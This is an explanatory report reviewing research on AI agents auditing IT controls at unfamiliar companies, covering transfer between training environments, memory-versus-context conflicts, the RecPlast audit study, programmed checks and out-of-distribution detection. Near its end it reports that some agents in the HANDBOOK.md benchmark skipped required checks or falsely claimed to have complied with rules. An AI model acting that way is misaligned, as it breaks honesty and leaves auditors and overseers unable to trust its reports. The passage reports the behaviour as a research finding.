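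To measure λ, the firm would need correct conclusions for a sample of the new company's changes, which is what the audit is supposed to produce. Ben-David and colleagues also give a simpler version of the bound, with a separate term for differences in the correct answers, and they expect that term to be small in practice. That is reasonable for spam, because most people agree about what spam is, but less so for audit evidence, because each company decides what its own records mean.

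Giving the agent the company's change policy can help, because a single rule, "accept the mark if the policy requires a code review first", might then be right everywhere, which would lower λ. But policies differ between companies, so d may rise, and the bound may stay close to 1 even for an agent that reads every policy correctly. The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, so the actual error can be far below it.

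A firm also can't calculate a useful bound for a real agent. When d is estimated from a sample of records, the bound has an extra term, which grows with the flexibility of the set of rules (its "VC dimension") and shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple set of rules with a VC dimension of 10, 1,000 records from each side and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 1.6. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out no error rate, and language models are far more flexible than this example. The theory also takes the evidence as given, whereas an agent chooses what to collect. The theory can help a firm identify what it would need to know, but the firm has to measure actual error rates through experiments.

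### Training in one environment, testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. The agents used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and the more successful kinds of attempt become more likely.

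All five environments were text simulations. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid to find objects. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model's success rates changed, in percentage points.

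| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | +12.2 (BabyAI) | −2.4 (ALFWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.5 (WebShop) | −9.8 (ALFWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +11.0 (BabyAI) | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | +5.9 (BabyAI) | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | +5.6 (TextCraft) | −18.3 (WebShop) |

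The smaller model followed the same pattern, gaining 18 to 79 points in environments where it trained and changing by −0.7 to +6.3 points on average in others. For both models, the overall average gain in environments where they had not trained was a little over 3 points.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's success rate in WebShop from 29% to 47%, apparently because both environments require searching. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole request into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. The same training lowered the larger model's success rate in ALFWorld from 27% to 17%.

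The worst loss came from training in BabyAI, after which success in WebShop fell from 29% to 10%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on this list and often failed to choose a valid action without it. An audit firm's own software could create a similar dependence. If an agent trains on a platform that lists the evidence available for each control, it may never learn to find evidence for itself, and at the company without tickets the bypass log will not be on any list. This risk is inferred from a grid game, but a firm can easily check for it.

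Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to differences in the environments' required knowledge, observations and actions. Agents improved most easily in TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little outside knowledge. Agents trained elsewhere had trouble with WebShop's long pages, and 21.9% of their failures there involved losing track of what they had already done or found, compared with 4.3% for agents trained in WebShop. Transfer to ALFWorld was hard because it returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so the agent can't learn what it did wrong. These explanations are plausible, but the five environments differ in all of these ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much each difference mattered.

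Some failures had little to do with unfamiliarity. In SearchQA, guessing or making things up accounted for 21.2% of failures among agents trained elsewhere and 23.8% among agents trained in SearchQA itself.

The same study helps separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, which the audit benchmarks could not do. Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model on only the easier WebShop tasks and tested it on the harder ones. Its success rate on the hard tasks rose from 17% to 78%. What the model learned therefore carried over well to harder tasks in the same shop but poorly to other environments. For an audit firm, this suggests that an agent's good results on simple controls at one client may predict its results on complicated controls there better than its results on simple controls at another client. However, nobody has shown this for audits, and the hard shopping tasks used the same pages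 and commands as the easy ones.

### Does training in more environments help?

A natural remedy is to train the agent in several environments. Xi and colleagues tried this with the larger model, training it in one environment after another and in all five mixed together. The model usually kept most of what it had learned. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3% in WebShop, almost the same as before, and 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained only there. Training in all five in sequence worked about as well as mixing them.

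This shows that one small model can learn five environments, but not whether that prepares it for a sixth. The results for pairs of environments are not encouraging. Xi and colleagues trained the model on each of the 20 ordered pairs and reported its scores in the three environments left out. Those scores averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. In a third of the cases, the model did worse than before any training.

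The choice and order of environments mattered more than the number. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised WebShop success from 29% to 53%, while adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered WebShop success from 38% to 23%. An audit firm that trains its agent on workpapers from 50 clients, all with ticket systems, may therefore improve it little for a client without one. Two environments are very few, though, and training in thousands may give a different result.

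### Which training did the least damage

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which properties of a training environment help an agent in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The four were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

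Liu and colleagues' main comparison started from a model that had already copied worked examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. In all 12 comparisons, further training in one environment lowered the model's success in another. Training in ALFWorld, for example, raised success there from 22% to 83% but cut it in SciWorld from 18% to 10%. This is worse than the small average gains that Xi and colleagues found, possibly because Liu and colleagues' model had already practised in most of the environments and so had more skill to lose.

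They ranked the four environments by how well agents trained in each one did elsewhere, then looked for properties that matched the ranking, and found two. One was how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. The other was how much planning a task takes, measured by the average number of steps, with a failed attempt counted as the maximum of 50. Agents trained in SciWorld and Sokoban, which were high on planning and fairly high on information, did best elsewhere. Agents trained in ALFWorld, which had about half as much text per step, did worst.

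Realism mattered less. ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar tasks, such as picking up objects and using equipment, yet agents trained on ALFWorld's household chores scored 10% in SciWorld, while those trained on the box-pushing puzzle scored 13%. Four environments are too few to establish a general law, and Liu and colleagues call this part of their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

They therefore tested one of the two properties directly. During training, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall was blue, to what the agent saw in half of its attempts. This raised success in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons, and in the best cases it recovered much of the loss. Training one agent in ALFWorld cut its success in WebShop from 34% to 15%, but only to 24% when the irrelevant text was added.

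Step-by-step reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent in ALFWorld without letting it write out its reasoning, it succeeded in WebShop only 1% of the time, compared with 30.5% for an agent that reasoned. In a similar pair of agents, the one without reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld itself, at 77% against 73%. A firm that tested agents only in ALFWorld could therefore choose one that would nearly always fail in WebShop. But agents trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without reasoning.

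The initial worked examples helped the model keep its performance during later training in the environments they covered, but made it more likely to lose performance in Sokoban, which they did not cover. After training in WebShop, a model without the examples kept its Sokoban score (12.5% before, 12.8% after), while the score of the model with them fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Fine-tuning an audit agent on a firm's old workpapers could have the same effect, making the agent more dependable on the types of control they cover and less dependable on the rest.

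### New names are easier than new rules

The environments in these studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which change caused which failure. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one small environment and changed it a piece at a time. An agent based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered questions about places in Beijing by calling 12 tools, such as one that finds the name for a given phone number. They trained one version by imitation, where the model copies worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning. Then they changed the users' requests, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole subject. The table gives the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly. A range means that the result depended on which tool they changed.

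| Change from training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 91 |
| Irrelevant text in the request | 75 | 61 |
| Replies in a new format | 82 | 90 |
| Same subject matter, moved to medical services | 59 | 88 |
| Error message that names a replacement tool | 49–65 | 89–90 |
| Empty reply, though another tool would work | 46–62 | 50–69 |
| Familiar tool name with a new function | 41–57 | 64–74 |
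| Tools that must run in the reverse order | 40 | 44 |

New formats made little difference. The move to medicine changed the requests, tool names and replies, but each medical tool corresponded exactly to an old one, and the reinforcement-learning agent lost only about 4 points. Reversing the order of the tools halved both agents' accuracy, because it changed which fact the agent needed in order to find the next, although the subject stayed the same. Lv and colleagues found that the agents often followed the order they had learned, even though the instructions stated the new one.

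The order of steps can be similarly reversed in an audit. At a company with tickets, an agent can start from the ticket and look up the release, but without tickets it has to start from the release and work back to the reviews. An agent that has learned the first order may cope with a ticket system in Portuguese but still make mistakes in an English-language repository without tickets.

The closest match to the word "approved" on the list of feature ideas is a familiar tool name with a new function. Lv and colleagues kept a tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid the old use, and provided a new tool for the job. The imitation-trained agent often called the old tool anyway. The reinforcement-learning agent did so less often, probably because it got no reward for wrong calls during training.

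However, irrelevant text in the request lowered the score of the agent trained with reinforcement learning by 30 points, compared with only 7 for the imitation-trained agent. This is a serious weakness for audit work, where the relevant sentence may be on page 40 of a policy. It may also be one of the easier weaknesses to reduce, given Liu and colleagues' results from adding irrelevant text during training.

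### Training for surprises

Lv and colleagues also tried to make the imitation-trained agent more robust. They altered 30% of its training examples so that tools had different names, replies contained unexpected messages, or an error made the task impossible. The altered examples showed the agent how to recover, or how to stop and say that it could not continue. In the hardest version of the test, when a familiar tool name had a new function, the ordinary agent lost about 50% of its usual accuracy, while the agent trained on the altered examples lost about 4%. It also handled reversed tools better.

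Lv and colleagues generated the training alterations without reference to the specific changes in the test, but the broad categories overlap, since both include new tool names and fatal errors. When they trained the agent on one kind of alteration at a time, it improved mostly on the matching kind of test. After training on examples of impossible tasks, the agent stopped at fatal errors 99% of the time, but its handling of renamed or redirected tools improved much less. The one exception was that training with new names also helped with reversed tools.

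Altered examples are a good way to prepare an audit agent for changes that someone has anticipated. A firm could rename the fields in its old test files, remove some of the tickets and move the approvals to another system. It would be harder to write examples for a control that nobody at the firm has seen.

Another approach is to train the agent to explore. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each training task. After a failure, the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong and used it in the next attempt. Training also gave earlier attempts credit for success in later ones, so a failed attempt could still earn credit if it uncovered something useful.

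They trained the model on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld and tested it on two others. On chores that involve cooling an object, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 43% with no training. On chores that involve moving two objects, the figures were 50%, 36% and 21%. These gains are much larger than the few points that Xi and colleagues saw between environments. But cooling an object is a lot like heating one, and the new chores took place in the same simulated homes and used mostly the same commands.

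The method's reliance on repeated attempts is a bigger obstacle to using it in audits. In WebShop, the explorer did worse than the best ordinary agent on its first attempt (68% against 73%) and pulled ahead only when it could try again, reaching 89% against 75% within three attempts. In the simulator, the agent gets feedback on whether it has succeeded, but nobody tells an audit agent to try again when it passes a control that does not work. Exploring first could still be valuable, but a firm would need another source of feedback, such as past audits in which people later discovered the right answer.

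### From small models and games to audits

There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to the models that audit firms use. The models in the training experiments have 3 to 8 billion parameters and started out weak at most of the tasks. Many of their failures came from not knowing which commands an environment accepts, a problem that a much stronger model can often solve by reading the instructions. Developers of leading models also train them on far more varied material than one game. The experiments also can't show a clear trend with model size. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model gained hardly more in new environments than the 3-billion one (3.4 points against 3.3), but the comparison covers only two small models from one family.

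An agent's performance in a new environment also doesn't show how much it gained from training elsewhere. After training in SearchQA, the larger Qwen2.5 model succeeded 46% of the time in SearchQA and 80% of the time in BabyAI, where it had never practised. BabyAI was easier, and the model was already fairly good at it before the training. Similarly, a leading model could audit a new client well because it already had the necessary skills, even if training on a firm's old workpapers did nothing to help it there.

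Some firms may do little or no fine-tuning and instead give a general model instructions and documents. If a firm does none, narrow training can't damage the agent, but its instructions can still be too narrow. The results on reversed tools and familiar names are a reason to examine those instructions. If they describe only the ticket procedure, the agent has to notice when the company does something different.

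Evidence from stronger models suggests that the problem shrinks with capability but does not disappear. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email, a calendar and a shop. GPT-5-mini completed 42% of the harder tasks. The researchers had another model sort 30 of its failed runs by cause. In 11, the agent had acted without getting information it needed, and in 10 it already had the information but acted against it. In one case, the user asked it to delete a payment card from every application, but it deleted the card from one and assumed that no other application had stored it.

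The remedy in this study needed no training. A second agent paused the main agent before it changed anything, searched the record for facts the main agent had overlooked, and made read-only requests to find any that were missing. Together with an instruction to explore first, this raised GPT-5-mini's success on the harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, improved by 10.8 points. Both models are older than the best ones in FinancialAuditBench, and everyday applications are simpler than a company's financial systems, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

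An audit agent would also need a different trigger for the check, because it mostly reads records and seldom changes them. The check should pause it just before it drafts a conclusion. At the company without tickets, a second agent could then ask who can bypass the review, and request the log. But the second agent would have to think of that question itself, and if both agents run on the same model with the same instructions, they may well overlook the same thing.

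## Why does an agent report the control it expects instead of the one in front of it?

A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, using two sources for each piece. One is its parametric knowledge, or memory: the patterns that training stored in its parameters, such as "a change ticket has an approver". The other is its context: the instructions, records and earlier steps in its current input. The two usually agree, and memory is then very useful for interpreting a terse log or an abbreviated column heading. At an unusual company they can conflict, and the finished answer does not show which source each part came from.

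What an agent learned in training can outweigh the evidence in front of it. Suppose the word "approved" beside a software change means approval of the code at 95% of companies and approval of an idea at the other 5%, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of code approval. The agent then reads a sentence in the company's planning guide that is four times as likely to appear if the word refers to ideas. The odds fall to 4.75 to 1, and a careful reasoner would still put the chance of code approval at about 83%. It would take three such sentences, each independent of the others, to lower that chance to 23%.

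Language models don't explicitly do this calculation, and they may weigh evidence much worse. But the example shows that it can be reasonable to expect the familiar control when evidence is thin. The agent's mistake is reporting the conclusion at 83% instead of collecting more evidence.

### When memory wins

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of knowledge conflict. The context can contradict the model's memory, two documents in the context can contradict each other, or the model's memory can be inconsistent, so its answer changes when someone rephrases the question. An agent could meet all three at the software company without tickets. The company's policy differs from the usual one, and a settings file might require one review where the policy requires two. The agent might also answer "no" when asked if anyone approved a change and "yes" when asked if anyone reviewed it.

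Early experiments on conflicts between context and memory gave very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name in a passage for another, and models still answered with the name they had memorized 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues instead gave models a fluent passage supporting a different answer, and the models followed it 96% of the time. When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages, models answered from memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases. The quality and amount of evidence explain much of the difference. When an audit agent meets one odd word in an otherwise ordinary record, its situation is closer to the name-swapping experiment than to the other two.

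Those experiments used old models, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established how each of six models answered a question on its own, then gave it a passage that supported or contradicted that answer. Even with instructions to use only the passage, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its original answer. GPT-5.2, the only leading commercial model of the six, had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points. Such contradictions made hardly any difference when the task was only to copy out a sentence. This suggests that an agent can extract a reviewer's name from an unfamiliar record fairly safely, but is more likely to make a mistake when deciding what the name proves.

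Models also make the reverse error, following the passage when they should rely on what they know. When the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% if the passage made a plausible case for a different answer. An auditor sometimes needs the agent to trust its general knowledge over the client's documents, for example when a company's policy counts a developer's sign-off on their own code as independent review. Making an agent trust those documents more would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

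The same bias can affect a model that checks another model's work. In one example, a passage said that people can treat most toothaches at home, and recommended motor oil. A model's answer repeated all this, and its main claim matched the answer key. GPT-4o's task was only to compare the answer with the key, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. An agent that reviews another agent's workpapers could similarly reject an accurate account of an unusual control.

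In principle, developers could adjust how much a model relies on its context and how much on its memory. Some of its components, called attention heads, seem to favour context and others memory. But Li and colleagues found in *Memory vs. Context?* that heads can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting a head may not work reliably. Audit firms that use closed models can't adjust the heads.

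### Learning new rules from documents

The experiments above mostly concern single facts, but an audit agent often has to learn a set of rules. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 collections of documents whose contents models are unlikely to know, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system. A model solved under 1% of the tasks without the documents, while GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% with them. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every requirement on a list averaging about 17 items. Newer models may do better.

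GPT-5.1 ignored something in the documents in 55.3% of its failures and misused something in 61.5% (one answer could do both). Weaker models tended to ignore more, but all ten misused the documents at similar rates. In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous goods urgently and asked for a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual had no such function. But its alternative plan left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required.

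GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that applied written laws and regulations, but only 16.8% of those that required finding a pattern in observational data. If audits are similar, an agent should make fewer errors on a strange policy that the company has written down than on an ordinary-looking practice that nobody has documented.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1's answers on the same benchmark met 76% of the individual requirements. When an answer missed exactly one requirement, about three-quarters of the time it was a local rule, such as a required check or a prescribed order of steps. The documents contained nearly all of these rules, but the user's request gave no hint of most of them. Similarly, the audit request "Test whether changes were approved" doesn't mention emergencies, so the agent has to realise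 that a sentence about them, perhaps 30 pages into a policy, changes what a complete test requires.

Models can also keep using an old rule after someone tells them it no longer applies. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) changed one logical or mathematical rule in standard problems and gives examples of fine-tuned models that still reasoned from the original rule.

A remembered rule can even lead a model to report a failure that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models the records of a simple board game in which every move was labelled "legal". The instructions described these as failing games and asked the models to choose safeguards to remove the failures. One safeguard was against breaking a "special rule". No model chose it when the records contained no pattern, but models chose it in 15 of 60 runs when pieces happened to return to the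 same square in some games. They explained that the repeated moves probably broke a rule, as they might in other board games, but this game had no such rule.

One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. The control conditions are more informative. The models invented no failures in 180 runs with patterns that resemble no familiar rule, such as moves along one column. Telling the models that the rules were complete reduced the count from 15 to zero, and so did an instruction that didn't presuppose failure. All five models still caught real violations every time.

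An audit firm can copy the neutral instruction by asking an agent to test a control instead of to find the failures. The statement that the rules are complete is harder to copy. It was true in the game because the researchers wrote all the rules, but an auditor new to a client seldom knows that a policy is complete, and telling the agent so could stop it from reporting real problems.

### The audit of RecPlast

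In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) tested agents on work much closer to a controls audit. They used IT-Grundschutz, an information security method published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). An organisation using it lists its assets, maps their dependencies, decides how much protection each needs, matches them to modules in a catalogue, and checks whether it meets the modules' requirements.

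The BSI has also published a worked example of a fictional manufacturer, RecPlast GmbH, with expert answers for every step. RecPlast has 134 assets, including rooms, computers, applications and business processes. The assets have 881 dependencies between them, and 3,497 requirements apply.

Muth and Margraf had GPT-4.1 turn the documents into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. Five agents then worked from this graph. One analysed documents, and another listed the assets and their dependencies. A third rated how much confidentiality, integrity and availability each asset needed. A fourth matched assets to modules, and the last decided whether RecPlast met each requirement and gave a citation. The researchers tried several models in these roles and compared each step separately with the BSI's answers. The table shows which model found the most correct items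 in each of three steps, and which was most accurate in the final check.

| Step | Size of the BSI's answer | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the assets | 134 assets | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Found 57.3%; 41.4% of its entries were correct |
| Map the dependencies | 881 links | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Found 70.1%; 43.6% of its links were correct |
| Match assets to modules | 137 matches | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Found 74.5%; 38.6% of its matches were correct |
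| Check the requirements | 3,497 verdicts | GPT-4.1 | 32% of its verdicts were correct |

The models listed too many assets, but the extra ones all appeared in RecPlast's documents. They did invent dependencies, frequently proposing links that are common in other organisations but unsupported by RecPlast's documents, such as a web server connecting to a particular type of database. This is the study's clearest example of models relying on memory over evidence. However, many of the wrong links joined the right components and only gave the wrong type of relationship.

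To catch invented links, the system looked in the knowledge graph for the component at the other end of each link an agent proposed, and confirmed the link if that component existed. As described, this check would remove a link to a database that RecPlast did not have, but would not remove an invented link between a server and a database that RecPlast did have.

The models also had trouble recognising unimportant assets. Sixty assets needed only normal protection for availability, but no model identified more than about 4% of them. Muth and Margraf attribute this to the models not knowing enough about the particular organisation. The auditor they interviewed thought it prudent to choose a higher protection level when in doubt, though unnecessary protection costs money.

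### Why 32% is worse than it looks

The last agent could answer "Yes", "No", "Partially" or "Dispensable" for each requirement. Accuracy alone is a poor measure when most controls work. The BSI's answer was "Yes" for 2,854 of the 3,497, so a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 82% while wrongly passing all 263 requirements that RecPlast met only partly or not at all.

GPT-4.1 does badly even with this allowance. It answered "Yes" 1,212 times, "No" 1,634 times, "Partially" 389 times and "Dispensable" 262 times. If someone had shuffled these verdicts and dealt them out to the requirements at random, the expected accuracy would have been

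0.347 × 0.816 + 0.467 × 0.028 + 0.111 × 0.047 + 0.075 × 0.109 ≈ 0.31.

In each product, the first number is the share of GPT-4.1's verdicts in a category and the second is the BSI's share. The actual 32% is hardly better than chance, so the verdicts carried almost no information about which requirements RecPlast met. GPT-4o mini (21%) and gpt-oss-120b (19%) scored well below the about 30% and 32% that shuffling their own verdicts would give. Results that far below chance are odd, and could be partly due to a mismatch between verdicts and requirements somewhere in the system.

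Most of the errors were false exceptions. GPT-4.1 answered "No" 1,634 times, but the BSI's answers contain only 97 "No" verdicts, so at least 1,537 of the model's must be wrong. Muth and Margraf conclude that models "cannot distinguish mentioning a security concept from proving its implementation". They may be right, but the test's design allows another explanation. RecPlast's documents include many policies and plans, which may not prove that anyone carried them out. The agent could not answer that the documents were inconclusive, so a model that found no proof may have chosen "No".

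All five models in the study were older or smaller than those now leading audit benchmarks, and a current model might do much better. RecPlast is tidy and uses consistent terms, and Muth and Margraf expect worse results on real documents. It is also public, so it may have been in the models' training data, and the study didn't compare it with a familiar company. The study therefore can't measure how much an unfamiliar control environment adds to the error rate, although the invented dependencies do show that memory can override or fill in for evidence.

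### Five errors at the company without tickets

The same mechanism can produce several different errors at the software company whose repository requires two reviews, though none of these errors comes from a published test of such a company.

The agent may misclassify a new control as a type it knows. At RecPlast, models often confused related modules and assigned modules meant for processes to applications. At the software company, the agent might classify the repository's block as "manager approval" and enter the first reviewer as the manager. The workpaper then describes an ordinary control, so a human reviewer has no reason to ask about administrators. IT-Grundschutz has a separate risk analysis for certain assets that fit no module, but none of the five agents performed it. An audit agent needs a similar option, such as a category for controls that match none of the usual types.

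An agent can also mistake a policy's description of a control for proof that the control operates. The company's policy says that two colleagues review every change before release, and the agent might cite this as evidence of operating effectiveness. But the sentence only helps to show the control's design, and it would still be in the policy if an administrator had bypassed the block for routine changes. At RecPlast, difficulty telling a description from proof seems to have led mostly to false exceptions, whereas here it would lead to a false pass.

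The agent may miss the bypass even if it knows that administrators can often override such a block and would say so if asked. It was told to check approvals, with no mention of a bypass.

An agent may also apply a rule the company does not have. Suppose the same two people review most changes to the billing program. The policy requires only two reviewers other than the author, but an agent that has learned elsewhere that reviewers should rotate could report hundreds of exceptions. An auditor might reasonably suggest rotation as an improvement, but the lack of rotation is not an exception to this control.

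The most damaging error may be a wrong assumption at the start that determines all the later steps. Suppose the agent assumes that nobody can change the main branch without review. It then asks the repository for a list of reviewed changes and samples from that list, so even testing the whole list would not reveal a change that bypassed review. The agent finds two reviews for each change it tests and passes the control. A second agent, which is testing revenue, relies on that pass and does less work. Each later step seems to confirm the assumption because the assumption determined what evidence the agent collected.

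Muth and Margraf describe a similar chain. In IT-Grundschutz, if an important process depends on an application and the application depends on a server, the server inherits the process's need for protection. If the agent misses a link, it can rate the server's need for protection too low. An agent that finds 70.1% of links, with independent misses, would find every link in a three-link chain only about a third of the time (0.701³ ≈ 0.34). Muth and Margraf scored each step separately, so they did not measure how far errors spread in practice.

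### Giving the agent local information

The simplest remedy is to give the agent a written description of the control. If the agent reads that the repository enforces reviews and that the company has no tickets, it has no reason to report 25 missing tickets. In the experiments by Sun, Bai and Dredze, repeating a passage made models more likely to follow it, so a firm might put the description beside each test step as well as at the top of the instructions. But the client usually supplies the description, which covers how people intend the control to work and may leave out the bypass because the person who wrote it never uses one.

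Walkthrough notes are better evidence because they describe what happened to a real change. They can correct an outdated description and give the agent an example of a genuine review. An ordinary change will not go through the bypass, so the auditor would also need to follow an emergency change and ask who can edit the settings. The notes then record what an experienced person thought to ask, which may be their greatest value to the agent.

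Retrieval can supply many more documents, but finding the right text is only part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods on CL-bench, including several kinds of retrieval and self-checking. GPT-5.1 with all the documents in its prompt scored 22.55% in their runs, and none of the methods beat that by more than one point. Better searching had little to add because the model already had everything it needed. Searching can also miss relevant text: a search for "change approval" will probably find the review policy but may miss a page about administrator accounts.

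Zhong and colleagues got better results by having the model list the rules in the documents before it answered, then check its draft against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, and the list alone, without the checking, raised it to 26.09%. Making the list after the answer didn't work. With lists from other tasks, the model did worse than with no list. An audit firm that reuses one client's checklist for another could cause the same kind of harm.

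This is a useful gain, but the model still failed most tasks. Agents also fail to follow rules they are given. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gave agents office tasks in 65 simulated companies, with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The handbooks contain the sort of rules that auditors test. Surge AI, which publishes the benchmark, gives the example of an expense over $5,000 that needs a manager's sign-off in a particular channel. The best agent in the original test passed 36.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 52.3%, according to Surge AI's leaderboard. Some agents in the original test skipped checks or falsely claimed to have complied with a rule. An agent may therefore fail to apply a client's policy manual even when it has been given the whole document.

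### Turning rules into code

A program can apply a rule the same way every time, however unusual the rule is. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with programmed checks on the figures in US company filings. If a filing reports total assets of 100 but current and noncurrent assets of 60 and 45, a check adds the two parts and flags the difference. The researchers tested the system on 1,000 known violations and counted an answer as right only if the system gave both the reported figure and the correct one.

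Most of the system's accuracy came from its programmed checks, which got 86.70% right on their own. Adding three agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this to 87.70%, while a single agent with the same tools scored 68.60%. In a smaller test, removing the checks cut the three-agent system's score from 88.67% to 62.00% with Sonnet and from 83.33% to 23.33% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Cases that no check covers are more relevant to unfamiliar controls. One check looks for negative figures where they are not allowed. The researchers compared a narrow version of this check, which left out many types of figure, with a wider one. They also compared agents that had to follow the checks with agents that could report violations the checks had missed. The table gives the percentage correct on 300 cases.

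| Model | Narrow check, must follow | Narrow check, may add | Wider check, must follow | Wider check, may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.67 | 84.33 | 86.67 | 88.67 |
| GPT-4o | 62.67 | 73.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.33 | 59.67 | 80.00 | 77.67 |

With the narrow check, Sonnet's judgement made up for most of the missing coverage, but Qwen's made the results worse. A firm therefore has to test its particular model and can't assume that the agent will fill the gaps in its code. Even Sonnet's gain is hard to interpret, because every case in the test was a real violation, so the test didn't penalise agents that would also report violations in sound filings.

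Someone still has to write the code for each new company, though a language model can do some of this. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant in which a model turns a written policy into rules that a program can run. When the driver turns on the air conditioning, the program reads the position of every window and works out which ones the policy requires it to act on. At the software company, a model could turn the change policy into two tests. The first would check that every ordinary change has two reviewers other than its author. The second would check that every bypass has an incident report and a review the next day, which would catch the four routine changes that nobody reviewed.

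But this works only if the policy includes those requirements and the model translates them correctly. If the policy doesn't cover who may edit the repository's settings, no rule will test that. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proves that agents in a certain design can never break the rules their designer has stated. The proof doesn't cover whether those rules express the real policy, and the system will enforce a wrong rule just as strictly. If someone at the software company wrote the rule as "every change has two reviews or an entry in the bypass log", all 1,200 changes would pass, including the four that nobody reviewed.

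## Can software detect that a case lies outside an agent's experience?

Programmed checks cover only the controls that someone at the firm has thought about. For other controls, the firm would want a warning when an agent meets an unfamiliar one, ideally before the agent drafts a conclusion. Machine-learning researchers call detecting unfamiliar cases out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and have worked on it for about a decade, mostly with programs that classify images. Nearly every method scores how familiar each case looks and raises an alert if the score falls below a threshold.

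Researchers usually grade such a score by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar case scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

### Scores from the model's output

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible answer, and the softmax formula turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

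pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The simplest method, proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), uses the largest of these probabilities as the score. The probability can be misleading on its own. The paper's classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was 0.90. The method did worse when unfamiliar cases resembled familiar ones. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

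Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier chooses between "pass" and "fail", with logits of 10 and 4 for one control and 5 and −1 for another. It gives "pass" a probability of 99.75% both times, although its logits were much higher for the first control. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps this information:

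E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T),

where T is a constant, often set to 1. Familiar cases tend to have low energy, so the score is −E, which is about 10 for the first control and 5 for the second. In one of the original tests, the researchers set each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The softmax method then wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images on average, and the energy score 33%.

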